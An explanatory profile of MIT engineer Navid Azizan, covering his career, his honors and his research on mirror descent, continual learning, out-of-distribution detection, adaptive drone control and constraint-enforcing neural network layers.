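# Navid Azizan: career, research and public statements on reliable AI

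## Who is Navid Azizan, and how did he come to MIT?

Navid Azizan is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning, control and mathematical optimization. Control is the branch of engineering that keeps machines working as intended by measuring what they do and correcting it. Optimization is the mathematics of finding the best option, such as the cheapest way to run a power grid or the settings that give a model the fewest errors. His research group studies how to make AI systems reliable, mainly for uses where a mistake is dangerous or expensive. Azizan has been an associate professor since July 2026. He studied in Tehran, Los Angeles and Pasadena, interned at Google DeepMind, and spent nine months at Stanford University before joining MIT in September 2021.

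Much of his work concerns learning-enabled systems, which are machines or programs, such as drones, that have learned some of their behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A controller is the rule that turns measurements of a machine's state (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt) into commands for its motors or other actuators. These systems usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers its error fastest.

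An engineer might use gradient descent to fit a model of how gusty wind pushes a drone. The drone's controller then uses that model to calculate how fast to spin each rotor. If the model is wrong, the commands will be wrong too, and the drone may drift off course or crash before anyone can step in. An engineer who puts a learned model inside a controller therefore has to ask how far to trust it.

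### His position at MIT

Azizan holds appointments in MIT's Department of Mechanical Engineering, where he belongs to the control, instrumentation and robotics area, and in the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), which is part of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Most of the chronology below is based on his MIT faculty page, *Navid Azizan*, which gives the dates of all his posts.

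The College exists partly to connect computing with other fields, and it does so through faculty who belong to both. According to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Shared faculty*, MIT created 25 positions that the College shares with departments across the university. Each is a single professorship with one appointment in an academic department and another in the College, through either IDSS or the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). Azizan's two posts follow this arrangement, whether or not MIT counts them among the 25. Faculty with IDSS appointments report to both the School of Engineering and the College, according to MIT News' *Portraits of the eight new engineering faculty* (2025).

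His third affiliation is the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), which draws its members from several departments. Azizan is one of its principal investigators, the professors who run research groups there. MIT founded it in 1940 as the Servomechanisms Laboratory, named after devices that use feedback to move a motor or other part to a chosen position and hold it there. Chua, McElvery and Friar (2022), in the laboratory's magazine, *LIDS All 2022 (Vol. 18)*, reported that it had more than 150 graduate students and postdocs and divided its research into four areas: control, optimization, communication networks and the statistical analysis of signals. Azizan also lists control and optimization among his interests.

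Azizan, a mechanical engineering professor, also advises doctoral students in other departments. Andrea Goertzen is in LIDS and chemical engineering, and Sunbochen Tang is in LIDS and aeronautics and astronautics. Azizan is also a core faculty member of two MIT centers, one for statistics and data science and one for computational science and engineering. MIT IDSS's *Navid Azizan wins Perkins Award for Excellence in Graduate Advising* (2025) adds the Operations Research Center to that list.

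Online sources give Azizan different titles. The profile *Navid Azizan* on the website of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a research partnership between MIT and IBM, still lists him as an assistant professor, a post he held until June 2026. His own page gives his title as "Hayes Associate Professor" at the top, but its list of posts shows the Hayes chair ending in June 2026, the month before his promotion to associate professor.

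The new title does not show whether Azizan has tenure, because MIT also has a rank of associate professor without tenure. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* reports that Vincent Sitzmann, a computer scientist, was promoted to that rank on July 1, 2026, the same month as Azizan's promotion. Azizan is not among the ten newly tenured professors in the School of Engineering's 2026 announcement, which MIT AeroAstro carried. Both facts are consistent with a promotion without tenure, but his absence from the list is weak evidence.

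### From Tehran to Caltech

Azizan won first place and a gold medal at Iran's National Physics Olympiad in 2008, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Navid Azizan*, a profile from the months before he arrived at MIT. He studied electrical engineering with a minor in physics at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran from September 2009 to July 2013. He moved to the University of Southern California (USC) that August and finished a master's degree in electrical engineering in May 2015.

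He started at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) a month later as a graduate research and teaching assistant in the Department of Computing and Mathematical Sciences, and stayed five and a half years. Caltech's library record for Azizan Ruhi's doctoral thesis, *Large-Scale Intelligent Systems* (2021), lists Adam Wierman and Babak Hassibi as his advisers. Both also sat on his thesis committee, with Steven Low and Yisong Yue.

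Azizan's two advisers had different specialties, which partly explains the breadth of his work. With Wierman he worked on electricity markets. The theses by Hassibi's students in Caltech Library's *Hassibi, Babak* include work on error-correcting codes, wireless networks, epidemic spread, power flow and control under uncertainty. Azizan's thesis has four parts, on epidemics, markets, distributed computation and the algorithms that train deep learning models. He also belonged to three Caltech research groups at once, as he noted in the biography attached to Azizan (2019), *Optimization Algorithms for Large-Scale Systems*.

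He wrote that biography in his fifth year, soon after his only time in industry, a research scientist internship at Google DeepMind from June to October 2019.

### One degree with two dates, one author with two names

Azizan and MIT date his doctorate to 2020, but Caltech's library dates the thesis to 2021. The library probably uses the year he formally graduated. Caltech holds its commencement in June, so a student who finishes in the autumn or winter formally graduates the following year. Azizan left his post as a graduate assistant in December 2020 and began at Stanford the same month, and the thesis file in the library has 2020 in its name.

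The case of Hikmet Yildiz, a contemporary who was also Hassibi's student, fits this explanation. The calendar in Caltech's *Events* (2020) lists his thesis defense on November 11, 2020, and the library also dates his thesis 2021. This one case doesn't prove the explanation, and the library record has no defense date for Azizan, but nothing in either record suggests that Azizan went to Stanford with his thesis unfinished.

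A search for "Azizan" alone can miss some of his Caltech papers, which show where his later interests came from. As a student he often signed himself Navid Azizan Ruhi. The library files his thesis under that surname, and he used it as first author of *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets* (2018), written with Dvijotham and colleagues. But he was already using Navid Azizan on the 2019 abstract, more than a year before he finished the thesis.

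### Stanford, and the years as assistant professor

Azizan was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford from December 2020 to August 2021, in Marco Pavone's Autonomous Systems Laboratory and the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Short biographies usually describe this as "a postdoc in 2021". During this period he also helped organize "Control meets Learning", an online seminar series on topics where his two main fields overlap.

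MIT had hired him before the fellowship ended. According to the School of Engineering's profile, he would start in September as an assistant professor in both Mechanical Engineering and IDSS. He remained an assistant professor until June 2026.

For four of those years, Azizan also held career development chairs, first the Esther and Harold E. Edgerton chair from July 2022 to June 2025 and then the Alfred H. and Jean M. Hayes chair from July 2025 to June 2026. MIT routinely gives these named, fixed-term professorships to faculty early in their careers, typically with research money, so they reflect support for a young professor more than a judgment of any particular result.

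The emphasis of Azizan's short biographies changed over these years. In 2019 he listed his interests as mathematical optimization, machine learning, networks and markets. By 2021 he had added control theory and dropped markets. In 2022, and still in May 2025, his group's stated aim was "enabling large-scale intelligent systems", with applications to autonomous machines and societal networks. In June 2026 the phrase was "reliable intelligent systems". His current page uses "reliable AI systems", with applications to "high-stakes and safety-critical settings".

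Azizan's biographies show that "reliable AI" is a recent name for a research program that grew out of optimization and networks. His work on reliability predates the label. His MIT-IBM profile lists a 2024 paper on measuring how reliable a model's internal representations are, which appeared while his biographies still described his work in terms of large-scale systems. Professors rewrite their biographies for different audiences and times, so the new wording is not good evidence that his research changed direction.

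### Honors for research

The largest research award on his list is a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research. MIT MechE's *Navid Azizan Receives NSF CAREER Award* quotes the agency's description of the program as its "most prestigious awards in support of early-career faculty". NSF considers applicants' plans and their potential as role models in research and education, as well as their past papers. Azizan's project, "Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomy", is about letting autonomous systems learn from data while staying within safety limits. The announcement is undated, but it names him as holder of the Hayes chair and mentions a 2026 teaching prize as recent news, so it dates from about the first half of that year.

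In 2020, Azizan won the "Sun", or gold, graduation award of the Information Theory and Applications (ITA) workshop, a yearly meeting in San Diego. He describes the award as the first of its kind. On the workshop's Graduation Day, PhD students and postdocs who are about to move on present overviews of their research, and the best talks win Sun, Sea and Sand awards, according to Columbia University's *Dr. Jhonatan Tavori received the ‘Sea Award’ for his presentation*, an account of a 2026 winner. Azizan won in his last year at Caltech, a few months after the DeepMind internship.

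He also claims best-paper awards from three venues, but the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence for the most recent is solid. On June 19, 2026, the Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) conference, which brings together researchers in machine learning, control theory and optimization, gave its Best Paper Award to Goertzen, Tang and Azizan for "ECO: Energy-Constrained Operator Learning for Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees" (MIT LIDS, *LIDS researchers win 2026 L4DC Best Paper Award*, 2026). The paper is about keeping a neural network's long-range forecasts of a chaotic system physically plausible. Goertzen and Tang contributed equally as student authors. The conference was held at USC, where Azizan earned his master's degree in 2015.

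The oldest of the three dates from his first year at Caltech, when Wierman was his adviser. Pourbahrami (2016), in *Best Student Paper at Greenmetrics*, reported that he won that prize at the 2016 workshop for the paper on price manipulation in electricity markets, two years before the journal version came out. Greenmetrics is a workshop connected with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) on how computing can improve environmental, economic or social sustainability. Azizan's current page lists the prize under "Best Paper awards", but it was the student award, for which fewer papers compete.

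The third is from the junior faculty interest group (JFIG) of INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research. Azizan's own listing is the only source for it so far. He gives no year or paper title, so it is unclear which work won.

Amazon, Google and MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, have also given him research awards. Companies generally give such awards to support a professor's future work, so they are evidence that industry finds his research direction useful, but weaker evidence about his results. *CDO Magazine*, a trade publication for chief data officers, named him to its list of Outstanding Academic Leaders in Data in 2023 and 2024. This reflects his standing among people who manage data professionally, and it counts for less than a prize that specialists award for a paper they have read.

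### Student fellowships, teaching and advising

Azizan received four fellowships at his two American graduate schools, USC and Caltech. The first two came from USC's provost and his department at Caltech. He then received an Amazon fellowship in artificial intelligence in 2017 and a data science fellowship in 2018 from PIMCO, an investment firm that deals mainly in bonds. The Amazon and PIMCO fellowships came before he had published most of the deep learning work he is now known for.

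Azizan has won three awards at MIT for his work with students. In 2023 he was named an Outstanding Mentor in the Undergraduate Research Opportunities Program (UROP), through which undergraduates join faculty research projects. In 2025 he received the Frank E. Perkins Award for Excellence in Graduate Advising, which MIT's Graduate Student Council gives each year to one faculty member from each school for "unbounded compassion and dedication towards students." It is the only one of his listed honors that comes from students. In 2026 IDSS gave him the Joseph A. Martore Excellence in Teaching Award.

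## What did he work on at Caltech, DeepMind and Stanford?

All four parts of Azizan's Caltech thesis deal with large systems such as power grids, transport networks and the internet. In the part on epidemics, he studies how diseases, fake news and computer viruses spread through a network. An exact model has to track every combination of infected and healthy members, and a network of 30 people has about a billion such combinations. Researchers therefore often use approximations that track only each member's chance of infection. The thesis has results on both kinds of model.

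The part on distributed computation (splitting a job across many machines) presents a faster way to solve large systems of linear equations and a coding technique that keeps a few slow machines from delaying the whole job. The part on markets includes his work on electricity prices, and the part on training algorithms includes his work on mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent.

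### Price manipulation in electricity markets

Azizan Ruhi and colleagues calculated how much more an aggregator could earn by holding back power. An aggregator is a company that manages many small energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels and home batteries, and sells their output together. A grid operator can find out whether a conventional power plant is down for repairs, but it can't check afterwards how much sun a few thousand roofs received, so an aggregator could withhold some power without anyone noticing. This would increase the company's earnings if the shortage raised the price enough.

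Their model follows the two-stage markets common in the United States. The operator schedules generation a day ahead, then sets prices in real time by finding the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the lines. Each bus, a point where generators, customers and power lines connect, has its own price. As an aggregator at one bus holds back more power, the price there stays flat until a line or generator reaches or leaves one of its limits, and then it jumps. The most profitable amount to hold back is always just enough to cause a jump.

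In their six-bus example, three transmission lines are already at capacity, and an aggregator generates 375.20 megawatts (MW) at a bus where the price is $20 per megawatt-hour. When it holds back 0.15 MW, or 0.04% of its output, the price rises to $25.80 and its revenue rises from $7,504 to $9,676 an hour. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues describe this as a perfectly legal way to manipulate prices.

They also simulated standard test grids with 14, 30 and 57 buses, letting the aggregator hold back 1% of its output at each of its buses. This often raised its profit by more than 25%, and the gain usually grew as the aggregator added buses. Finding the best plan is hard in general, because each plan changes the prices it is meant to exploit. For grids that branch like a tree, as local distribution networks usually do, they found an algorithm that gets as close to the best plan as the user wants, in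 time proportional to the number of buses. A regulator could also use it to look for weak points in a market.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. In the model, the aggregator knows the whole grid and its current state, and has no rival attempting the same manipulation. The researchers defend the assumption of full knowledge by arguing that a well-designed market should withstand even a fully informed participant. They also raised demand in the test grids until some lines were congested, because the manipulation depends on congestion.

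### Mirror descent

Azizan's work with Hassibi starts from the question of why training a large neural network usually produces one that does well on new data. These networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Each example gives one equation for the parameters to satisfy, so there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many settings fit the training data perfectly. Some of those settings do badly on new data.

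A model with two parameters might predict w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 and have a single training example, with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Any pair with w1 + 2 × w2 = 5 fits that example perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). For a new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 5, 1 and 0.

Gradient descent starting at (0, 0) always moves in the direction (1, 2), because that lowers the error fastest. With a step size of 0.1, it goes to (0.5, 1) and then (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time, and approaches (1, 2). Of all the perfect fits, this is the closest to the start in ordinary distance.

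Mirror descent changes which fit counts as closest. The user picks a function ψ, the potential, which must be smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat or straight stretches). The update is:

grad ψ(w_new) = grad ψ(w_old) − step size × grad Loss(w_old)

"Grad" stands for the gradient, the list of a function's slopes with respect to each parameter. If ψ is half the sum of the squared parameters, grad ψ(w) is w, and the update is ordinary gradient descent. For any other ψ, the algorithm converts the parameters into a second set of coordinates, takes the gradient step there and converts back.

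Suppose ψ is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, each raised to the power 1.1. This is close to the plain sum of absolute values, which doesn't qualify as a potential because it has sharp corners. In the converted coordinates, the algorithm still moves along (1, 2). Converting back in effect raises each coordinate to the tenth power, so the second parameter is 1,024 times as large as the first. The result is about (0.002, 2.499), close to (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

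Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, proved that the same thing happens in every linear model with more parameters than data. Mirror descent converges to the perfect fit w with the smallest D(w, w_start), where D is the Bregman divergence, the measure of distance that goes with ψ:

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − grad ψ(v) · (w − v)

The step size can stay fixed, but it must be small enough that ψ minus the step size times the loss on any single example is still convex. For gradient descent with squared error, a step size of at most 1 divided by the squared length of the longest input is small enough. In the example, that limit is 1/5. If training starts at the lowest point of ψ, it ends at the perfect fit with the lowest ψ. Researchers call this effect implicit regularization, because the algorithm leads to one kind of solution even though nobody added a penalty for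 the others. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues had already shown that if mirror descent starts at the lowest point of ψ and reaches a perfect fit in a linear model, that fit must be the one with the lowest ψ. Azizan and Hassibi added the conditions under which it reaches a perfect fit.

Their proof uses an identity for gradient descent. The squared distance from the start to any perfect fit equals the squared distance from the current point to that fit, plus a sum that depends only on the errors so far. In the example, that sum approaches 5 as training approaches (1, 2). The fit (5, 0) is at squared distance 25 from the start and 20 from (1, 2), and the fit (0, 2.5) is at 6.25 from the start and 1.25 from (1, 2). Because the difference is 5 for every perfect fit, the fit closest to where training ends is also the closest to the start, and that fit is (1, 2) itself.

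Hassibi had worked with similar identities in the 1990s, in the theory of controllers that withstand worst-case disturbances. The identity also implies that, even in the worst case, gradient descent with a small enough step keeps its prediction errors within a bound set by the noise in the data and the error in its starting point. No other algorithm can guarantee a tighter bound.

Deep networks are not linear, and in 2018 Azizan and Hassibi called their arguments about them "speculative". Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019) replaced those arguments with an approximate theorem in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*. The theorem applies when training starts near the set of perfect fits, in a region where the loss on each example behaves roughly as if it were convex and the model's first and second derivatives are bounded. Mirror descent with a small fixed step then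 converges to a perfect fit very near the one closest to the start. As the start gets closer to the set, the gap between these two fits shrinks faster than the starting distance. They argue that random starts in very large networks should be close enough, because the set has so many dimensions that part of it is almost always nearby. This may still not be true of a particular network.

They tested the prediction on two sets of images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on MNIST from six random starts and ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 from eight. From each start, they trained the network separately with each of four potentials, which were sums of absolute values raised to different powers, until it classified every training image correctly. The table compares the toy example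 with the ResNet-18 results.

| Power used in ψ | Fit reached in the two-parameter example | Final weights of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | Close to (0, 2.5) | Many at or near zero |
| 2 (gradient descent) | (1, 2) | Roughly bell-shaped spread |
| 3 | (1.31, 1.85) | Fewer near zero |
| 10 | (1.58, 1.71) | Almost all nonzero |

Each run's final weights were closer to its starting point than any other run's final weights were, measured by the divergence for that run's potential. From one start, gradient descent ended 562 units away in the Euclidean measure, and the next closest algorithm ended 1,240 away. The comparison covers only the fits these runs found, because nobody can search all the perfect fits for a closer one. The results agree with the theorem but can't show that its assumptions hold for these networks.

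The choice of potential also affected accuracy on new images. All four scored around 99% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the power of 10 did best and the power near 1 did worst, although many researchers had expected networks with many zero weights to do better on new data. In the journal version, Azizan, Lale and Hassibi also tried a power of 14, which consistently beat gradient descent. The CIFAR-10 ranking comes from one network and one dataset, and the theorem doesn't explain it, since it covers only which perfect fit training reaches. The theorem also requires a perfect fit to exist, so it doesn't apply to models with too much data to fit exactly. Azizan's MIT group continued this work in *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023).

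### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

At DeepMind, Azizan worked on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at the old one, even though it could have learned both together. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using the idea that if many parameter settings solve one task, some of them may also solve a second.

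After the first task, their method computes and saves the gradient of the network's output for the correct class for each of a sample of training images. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters alters that output most, so a small move at right angles to it leaves the output almost unchanged. During the second task, the method subtracts from every training step the part that lies along the saved directions. For example, if the saved direction is (1, 0) and the training step for the new task is (3, 4), the method subtracts (3, 0) and takes the step (0, 4). This shorter step still lowers the error on the new task if it is small enough.

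The method saves gradients of the output rather than the loss, because the loss gradient is nearly zero for an image that the network has learned well and would leave almost nothing to protect. The protection is only local, because the right directions change as the parameters move and the method keeps using the old ones. Farajtabar and colleagues cite Azizan's work with Hassibi, among other papers, for the claim that a parameter setting that works well for both tasks lies nearby.

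They tested the method on three versions of MNIST, each with five tasks learned in sequence. One version scrambled the pixels differently for each task, one rotated the digits by 0 to 40 degrees, and one split the ten digits into pairs. The table gives the network's accuracy on the first task after training on all five. A-GEM and EWC are rival methods. A-GEM keeps some old training images, and EWC penalizes changes to important parameters.

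| Method | Scrambled | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| Training with access to all earlier data | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

These results were strong for 2019, though the problems were small. Unlike A-GEM, the method keeps no old images, which helps when the data are private. But the comparison favors it on memory, because both methods could store 200 items and its items are much larger. A-GEM stores images of 784 numbers each, while this method stores gradients, which have one number for every parameter in the network, about 90,000 here. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls this kind of storage prohibitive in deep learning.

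Farajtabar and colleagues also reported that large step sizes hurt their method and that every method they tried failed badly when tasks were very different from each other, such as when digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama later proved in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) that the method resists forgetting in an idealized setting where the gradients of the network's outputs stay fixed during training. They found that these gradients change in real networks and that this affects how well the method works.

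### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

At Stanford, Azizan and two colleagues used similar geometry to detect inputs unlike the training data. In the two-parameter example, the training data fix the value of w1 + 2 × w2, but the parameters can still change along the direction (2, −1) without affecting the fit. Every perfect fit therefore predicts 10 for a new input (2, 4), but the prediction for (1, 0) depends entirely on which perfect fit training reached.

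Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a score for already-trained networks. Their method, SCOD, estimates how much a prediction would change if the weights changed in directions that the training data don't constrain. It starts from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions on the training data are to every combination of weight changes. For a network with a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries, so SCOD compresses it with random projections in one pass through the data, a technique called sketching, and keeps only the most influential directions. For each new input, SCOD computes the gradient of the network's output, reduces the part along the kept directions and uses the size of what remains as the score. Leaving out minor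 directions can only raise the score, which makes SCOD more likely to treat an input as unfamiliar.

The researchers tested SCOD on six problems. In one, they trained a network on data about red wines, then tested it on white wines. In another, they trained a network on pictures from a wing-mounted camera on clear mornings, then tested it on pictures from other times of day and other weather. SCOD generally told familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than other methods that work on an already trained network. It often matched or beat Deep Ensembles, a method that trains several networks from scratch (five in these tests) and compares their answers.

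SCOD did worse on CIFAR-10 than the classifier's own uncertainty when it used all of the network's layers. Restricting it to the last layers improved its performance. The researchers suspect this is because the early layers respond to generic features found in most photographs. In most of the tests, the unfamiliar inputs came from a plainly different source from the familiar ones. A high SCOD score is a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs.

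### Training a controller for the job it will do

Azizan's other 2021 paper from Stanford, *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, is about a drone flying in wind. An adaptive controller uses the drone's drift from its intended path to keep correcting its estimate of the wind's force during flight. Engineers normally have to supply the formulas that make up this estimate, which are hard to write down for aerodynamic forces. Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2021) had a neural network learn them from recorded flights.

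They used meta-learning, which means training a system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Here, each task is one path to follow in one wind. At the inner level, the adaptive controller flies a single path in simulation, adjusting its estimate as it goes. At the outer level, gradient descent improves what all the tasks share, which is the features and the controller's gains. The gains set how strongly the controller reacts to errors. The goal is to lower the average tracking error, the gap between the drone's actual and intended motion, with a small penalty for control effort.

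Richards and colleagues argue that the controller only has to cancel the wind's force along the path, which it can do with a wrong estimate of the wind itself. They therefore disagree with earlier methods, which looked for the features that best fit the recorded data because a more accurate model was expected to improve control. They assumed they had no exact model of the drone to simulate, so they fitted a rough model to each recorded flight and trained the controller to adapt to all of these models.

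They tested the new controller on a simulated rotorcraft that moves in a vertical plane. Winds reached at most 6 meters per second in training and up to 10 in the tests, which covered 200 new paths. With the same gains, the new controller had a lower average tracking error than both a standard controller with no learned model and an adaptive controller whose features came from fitting data. Its error was similar whether training used 2 recorded flights or 50. The data-fitting controller matched it only with many flights and certain gains. The new controller used slightly more control effort.

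All of these flights were simulated, and the aircraft could push itself in any direction independently, which an ordinary four-rotor drone can't do. The proof that the drone converges to its path applies only if the learned features can reproduce the wind's force exactly, which an engineer generally can't know. The same four researchers returned to the subject in *Control-oriented meta-learning* (2022), and *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated Mirror Descent* (Tang, Sun and Azizan, 2024) combined the approach with mirror descent.

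## How does his MIT lab try to make learned control safe and stable?

Control engineers distinguish stability from safety. A stable machine returns to its intended path after a disturbance, while a safe one never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision. A stable drone can still hit a wall on the way back to its path. Azizan's lab at MIT works on both properties, and his CAREER project, "Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomy", sets out his plans for the work.

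According to the National Science Foundation's *CAREER* abstract, the award is worth $659,678. A grants database lists a deadline of March 31, 2031, probably the project's end date. CAREER awards normally last five years, so the project probably began around April 2026.

The abstract lists three weaknesses of learned components and describes planned work on each. The components can violate constraints, so Azizan will build networks whose outputs always satisfy them. The components can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so he will develop ways for a running system to estimate its own uncertainty. They can scale poorly when many machines have to coordinate, so he will extend the safety guarantees to groups of machines. He plans to test the results in robotics, transportation and building energy. The lab had already published the three methods described below, and the abstract mentions the last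 one, HardNet.

### Learning a model that yields a controller

In a linear system, the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the command and A and B are fixed tables of numbers. A standard way to control such a system is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which gives the command that best balances error against effort. Most machines aren't linear, so engineers often approximate them with a linear system near the target. The approximation gets worse as the machine strays from the target.

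The four researchers who designed the 2021 Stanford controller, including Richards and Slotine, used an exact form instead in *Learning Control-Oriented Dynamical Structure from Data* (2023). They wrote the rate of change of the state x as A(x)x + B(x)u, where u is the control input. This looks linear, but the matrices A and B change with the state.

A pendulum shows how this works. Let q be its angle from hanging straight down, in units where its acceleration is −sin q + u. This can be rewritten as −a × q + u, where a = sin q / q. Near the bottom, a is about 1. At 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, it is 0.45. A linear approximation made at the bottom keeps a at 1 everywhere, so at 2 radians it overestimates gravity's pull by more than a factor of two.

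At each step, the controller treats *a* as fixed, solves the LQR equation, applies the command and repeats from the next state. If angle, speed and effort count equally, the command for a pendulum at rest is −*k* × *q*, with *k* = √(*a*² + 1) − *a*. So *k* is about 0.41 near the bottom and 0.64 at 2 radians, where the motor has to push harder because gravity helps less.

To follow a moving path, the controller needs the same kind of formula for the gap between the actual and planned states. Richards and colleagues showed that one exists whenever the dynamics have continuous derivatives. It is hard to find by hand, so they trained neural networks to learn it together with the dynamics. The training penalized wrong predictions of the machine's motion, as well as disagreement between the learned dynamics and formula at 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of states.

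They tested the controller in simulation, on a spacecraft with an off-center mass and on a two-rotor aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. One baseline fitted an ordinary model and linearized it. Another learned a model, a controller and a certificate together, the certificate being a function that proves stability if it meets certain conditions everywhere. They also ran a linearized controller that used the true dynamics.

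On the aircraft, the new controller needed only 100 data points to track paths better than the controller given the true dynamics. On the spacecraft, which is nearly linear, it tracked almost as well. The comparison somewhat favors the new controller, because the other one used only a linear approximation of the true equations. The data also helped, since each point gave the exact rate of change at a state drawn at random from the whole range. When the data came from simulated flights of 500 samples each, the new controller needed five flights to track better than the other one on the aircraft.

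Much of the gain came from a better model, since the linearized controller also improved greatly when the researchers gave it the model learned alongside the formula. In MIT News' *A simpler method for learning to control a robot* (2023), Nikolai Matni, a control researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, praised this use of structure to guide learning.

Richards and colleagues proved that the exact form exists, but they did not prove that the learned controller is stable. Even with a perfect model, theory guarantees stability only near the target. They presented the work partly as a critique of methods that look for certificates by penalizing violations at sampled states, because a condition that holds at every sample can still fail between samples. Their own formula relies on the same kind of sampling, although they don't claim a guarantee from it. If the model is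 wrong, only testing can show whether the controller still works.

### Adapting to wind in flight

The 2023 method learns one model and does not update it afterward, but a drone in changing wind has to keep adjusting. The 2021 Stanford controller addressed that problem, and Tang and colleagues extended it in a paper they presented at the L4DC conference in 2025.

They write the wind's force as a set of features multiplied by a list of coefficients. The features describe how the force depends on the drone's motion, and the coefficients describe the particular wind. Meta-learning sets the features and the gains before flight, as in the 2021 controller, but it now also chooses the distance measure for mirror descent. The controller then adjusts only the coefficients during flight.

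The potential ψ is again a sum of absolute values raised to a power p, but now the values are the coefficients. The researchers searched only this family because searching every possible potential would be intractable. Training starts at p = 2, which is ordinary gradient descent, and adjusts p along with everything else to lower the average tracking error across many winds. The final value was p = 2.2. At this power, other things equal, a coefficient of 0.1 changes about 2.5 times as fast as a coefficient of 10, whereas at p = 2 they would change at the same rate.

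The table compares the new controller with the lab's earlier one, which keeps p at 2, on a simulated ten-second flight around a double loop.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Error with p = 2 | Error with p = 2.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0171 | 0.0095 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.0443 | 0.0172 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.0910 | 0.0303 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.1738 | 0.0483 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.2746 | 0.0714 | 74% |

The advantage grew with the wind, even though the training winds averaged about 2 meters per second and never exceeded 6. The size of the reduction is less certain because Tang and colleagues call their measure the root-mean-square error, but the formula they give has no square root. If the figures follow that formula, the root-mean-square error fell by only 25% at the lowest wind speed and 49% at the highest.

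All of the paper's results come from simulations, and its training flights were simulated too. In the MIT News story *AI-enabled control system helps autonomous drones stay on target in uncertain environments*, Zewe (2025) reported a 50 percent cut in tracking error in simulations, but also wrote that the method had succeeded in "both simulations and real-world experiments". The paper reports no real-world experiments. Later in the story, Zewe wrote that the team was "now performing hardware experiments", which fits the paper better.

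The new controller comes with a stronger theorem than the 2021 one, whose proof required features that reproduce the wind's force exactly. Tang and colleagues allow a mismatch of up to δ between the true and learned features. They proved that the tracking error eventually settles within

constant × δ × (size of the wind's coefficients) / (smallest gain)

The error bound is proportional to δ, and the error goes to zero if δ is zero. The proof assumes a steady wind, known dynamics apart from the wind, and a drone that can push in any direction with unlimited thrust.

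An engineer can't easily use this bound to keep a drone away from a wall, because that requires a value for δ, the worst mismatch over every possible state, including states the drone never visited in training. Without that value, the theorem shows that the error is limited but not whether the limit is a centimeter or several meters.

### Building constraints into a network

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, worked on safety more directly. Programmers usually teach a network to obey a rule by adding a penalty to its training whenever it breaks the rule. This makes violations rarer but can't exclude them, especially for inputs unlike the training data. HardNet adds a final layer that corrects the output y so that lower ≤ Ay ≤ upper, where the table A and both limits can change with the input:

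corrected y = y + A⁺ [max(0, lower − Ay) − max(0, Ay − upper)]

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts a required change in Ay into a change in y.

For example, a robot 2 meters from a wall might have to keep its speed in meters per second no higher than its distance from the wall in meters. Here A is 1 and the upper limit is 2. If the network outputs 3, the layer changes it to 3 − max(0, 3 − 2) = 2. The layer leaves an output of 1 unchanged.

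With several constraints, correcting one violation could cause another. HardNet avoids this by keeping the value of every satisfied constraint unchanged. Suppose a network outputs (3, 0), the first number may not exceed 2, and the sum may not exceed 4. The layer returns (2, 1), which fixes the first number and keeps the sum at 3. The nearest allowed point is (2, 0), so HardNet sometimes moves an output further than necessary. But it needs only one formula, whereas finding the nearest point generally means solving an optimization problem for every input.

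Min and Azizan proved that the corrected output meets the constraints for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The proof requires that some output can satisfy all the constraints at once and that no row of A is a combination of the others. The second condition means there can't be more two-sided constraints than outputs. They also proved that a large enough network with this layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function that obeys the constraints, over a bounded range of inputs, though training may not find such a network.

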